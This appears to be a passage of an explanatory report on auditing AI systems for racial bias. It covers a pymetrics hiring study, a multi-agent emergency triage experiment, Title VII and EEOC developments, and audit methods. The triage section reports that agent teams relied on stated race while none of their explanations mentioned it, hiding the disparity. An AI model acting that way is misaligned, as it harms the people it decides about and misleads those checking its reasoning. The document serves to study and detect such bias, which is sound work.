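*Stanford study reveals bias toward Black and Asian applicants in AI hiring* (Sunil, 2026) quotes the researchers' summary, in which 26% of Black applicants applied for positions where the system "discriminated" against their group. In the paper, 26% is the share of applications, and the share of applicants is 31%. The article also says that the tool had found ways to identify applicants' race, which the researchers did not test. A gap in selection rates can arise without a model identifying race, as it does when the model uses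 only a district.

Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% received no recommendation from pymetrics, which is more than independent decisions would produce. No test of a single model could show this pattern. The researchers attribute it partly to reliance on a single vendor, because each applicant's game results counted towards every application they made within 330 days.

For comparison, they used an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large companies. Repeated rejections there were about as common as chance would predict. But the economists had designed their applications to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability, and weaker ones would get more rejections even from unrelated employers. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the pattern comes from sharing a vendor.

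### One word and sixty runs

*Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested a whole system instead of a single model. Each of 120 real emergency cases was described in versions that differed only in one word, as in "a 47-year-old Black male" and "a 47-year-old White male". Teams of five AI agents rated how urgently each patient needed care, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The agents first answered alone, then read some of the other agents' answers and revised their own in two rounds. A final call to the same model turned the five answers into one decision.

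The researchers used five language models and four arrangements of who could read whose answers, and ran each of the 20 combinations three times. The average decision was more urgent for the Black version in 57 of the 60 runs, and there was no difference in the other three.

The differences were small, between 0.02 and 0.07 levels on average. One team built from the model Qwen3 had an average difference of 0.047 levels. Out of 360 pairs of decisions, it gave the more urgent level to the Black version in 23 and to the white version in 6. The two decisions were the same in the other 331.

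Wang and colleagues did not use a paraphrase as a baseline edit, but the consistent direction of their results partly makes up for that, because random sensitivity to wording would have favoured the white version in some runs. But the 60 runs all used the same 120 cases, so they are not independent. The Hispanic and Asian versions also received more urgent decisions than the white version in nearly every combination, so the word "White" may have lowered the urgency as much as "Black" raised it.

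Checking one version at a time did not reveal the difference. The decisions were about equally accurate for both versions when judged against the urgency levels in the hospital's records. In one experiment the agents also had to explain their decisions, and none of the 1,983 explanations for the differing decisions mentioned race.

Removing race from the text that the final call received didn't help either, because the agents' answers already differed. Telling the final call to ignore race had little effect. Asking every agent to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. The researchers call this "disparity laundering", because the team turns an unequal result into a consensus that looks ordinary.

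The researchers also claim that every model had some team arrangement that amplified its bias, but the evidence for this is weak. The arrangement can't affect the agents' first answers, which they give before reading anything, but for the model Mistral the gap in first answers still ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across the four arrangements. That variation is due to chance, and it is larger than most of the changes the researchers attribute to discussion.

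They also go too far in concluding that the "only defense" is to make the bias visible by showing agents different versions of the same patient. Omitting race from every agent's description necessarily removes this gap, and it barely changed accuracy in their own test. However, it would not remove other clues to race, which real records often contain.

The experiment shows that these teams relied on the stated race, whatever one thinks an edited race represents. It can't show harm to patients, because the teams were research prototypes, no nurse or doctor acted on their decisions, and all the cases came from one source. It also isn't clear which group would be worse off. The models tended to rate cases as less urgent than the hospital had recorded, so their more urgent decisions for Black patients were often slightly closer to the record. White patients might therefore have waited too long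 in a real emergency department.

### Which evidence fits which legal claim?

American employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination, as the National Law Review explains. Disparate treatment means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that harms one group more than others, and it can be unlawful even if nobody intended to discriminate. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers both.

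Edit tests are best suited to claims of disparate treatment, because they show whether the decision would have been different if the application had named another group. Selection rates are suited to claims of disparate impact. The district model could lead to a disparate impact claim, while the model with separate cut-offs treats people differently by design. Since 1991, Title VII has explicitly forbidden employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race or sex, so a repair that uses separate cut-offs to equalise error rates can break the law.

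Each type of evidence can also support the other claim. Outcome data can help show that an employer acted on purpose. An edit that reveals reliance on the district can help applicants identify the practice that caused unequal selection rates, which they have to do in a disparate-impact case.

A disparate-impact case has three stages. First, the applicants show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. Selection rates like those in the pymetrics study are relevant only to the first stage.

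The federal government has largely stopped enforcing this part of the law. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency responsible for Title VII, announced that it would end investigations based solely on disparate impact, according to a letter from Representative Bobby Scott. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel then argued in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 9, 2026) that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects regardless of intent, and so push employers to make decisions by race.

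Their main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates did better. The court ruled that this was unlawful disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. An employer that withdraws a hiring model because of its racial results could face the same objection.

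The Office of Legal Counsel prefers a reading of Title VII under which an employer would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The pymetrics games might well meet that standard. But the office's opinion guides federal agencies and doesn't bind courts. HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) notes that employers can still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII and under state and local laws.

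On December 8, 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the selection standards in its 1978 guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. The vote did not change Title VII. Under a plan the National Law Review described before the vote, the change was projected to take effect in January 2027, and other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. Applicants can still sue. In June 2026, a federal judge ruled that Workday, which sells hiring software, must face claims that its AI screening broke California law and the federal ban on disability discrimination, according to Sunil.

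New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have an independent auditor check automated hiring tools for bias. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's example calculation seems to merge data from different employers and positions. The same kind of merging hid adverse impact in the pymetrics totals. They also cite research showing that employers can avoid the law by deciding that it doesn't apply to them.

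The European Union's AI Act classifies hiring systems as high-risk. Companies that sell or use them will have to examine training data for bias, keep logs and provide human oversight, among other duties. The Act sets no numerical limit like four fifths. Its high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for hiring systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

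### What can an outside auditor learn?

If a system accepts test inputs, an auditor can run edit tests on it, with a baseline edit for comparison, without access to the model's weights, the employer's decisions or the outcomes. These tests can show that the tested version of the system relies on a particular word, but a null result applies only to the edits the auditor tried.

An auditor who can't query the model may still be able to run a résumé audit of the employers who use it. The employers' replies reflect the model, the threshold and the recruiter, so the audit covers more of the hiring process than a test of the model alone. In the experiment with 83,000 applications, there was discrimination against distinctively Black names at about 7% of positions, according to Bommasani and colleagues. The replies can't show whether software or a person was responsible for the discrimination. The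 method also works poorly for systems like pymetrics, because nobody can play the games the same way twice under different names.

Documents can reveal a fault that counterfactual edits can't. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes the question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. Anyone who knew that the care-management score predicted spending could have asked that question, but they would have needed the hospital's records to find out how many patients the fault affected. Obermeyer and colleagues observe that outsiders who lack the training data, the label and the prediction method can often document a disparity but have to guess at its cause.

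Public data are becoming scarcer in the United States. On the day it voted on the guidelines, the EEOC also voted to stop requiring large companies to report the race and sex of their workers, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Those reports covered employees, not applicants, so they couldn't be used to calculate selection rates, but they could help researchers decide where to look. Bommasani and colleagues depended on a company that chose to share its records and had agreed not to control what they published. They worry that their findings will discourage other companies from sharing theirs, and suggest that legislators consider requiring companies to give researchers access.

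An outside auditor could still learn something by testing the district model. Editing the group word would reveal nothing, but editing the address would show that the model selects people from one district. Census figures might then show that 60% of one group and 30% of the other live there. The auditor would have good reason to suspect unequal selection rates, but would need the employer's records to see who applied and who was hired.
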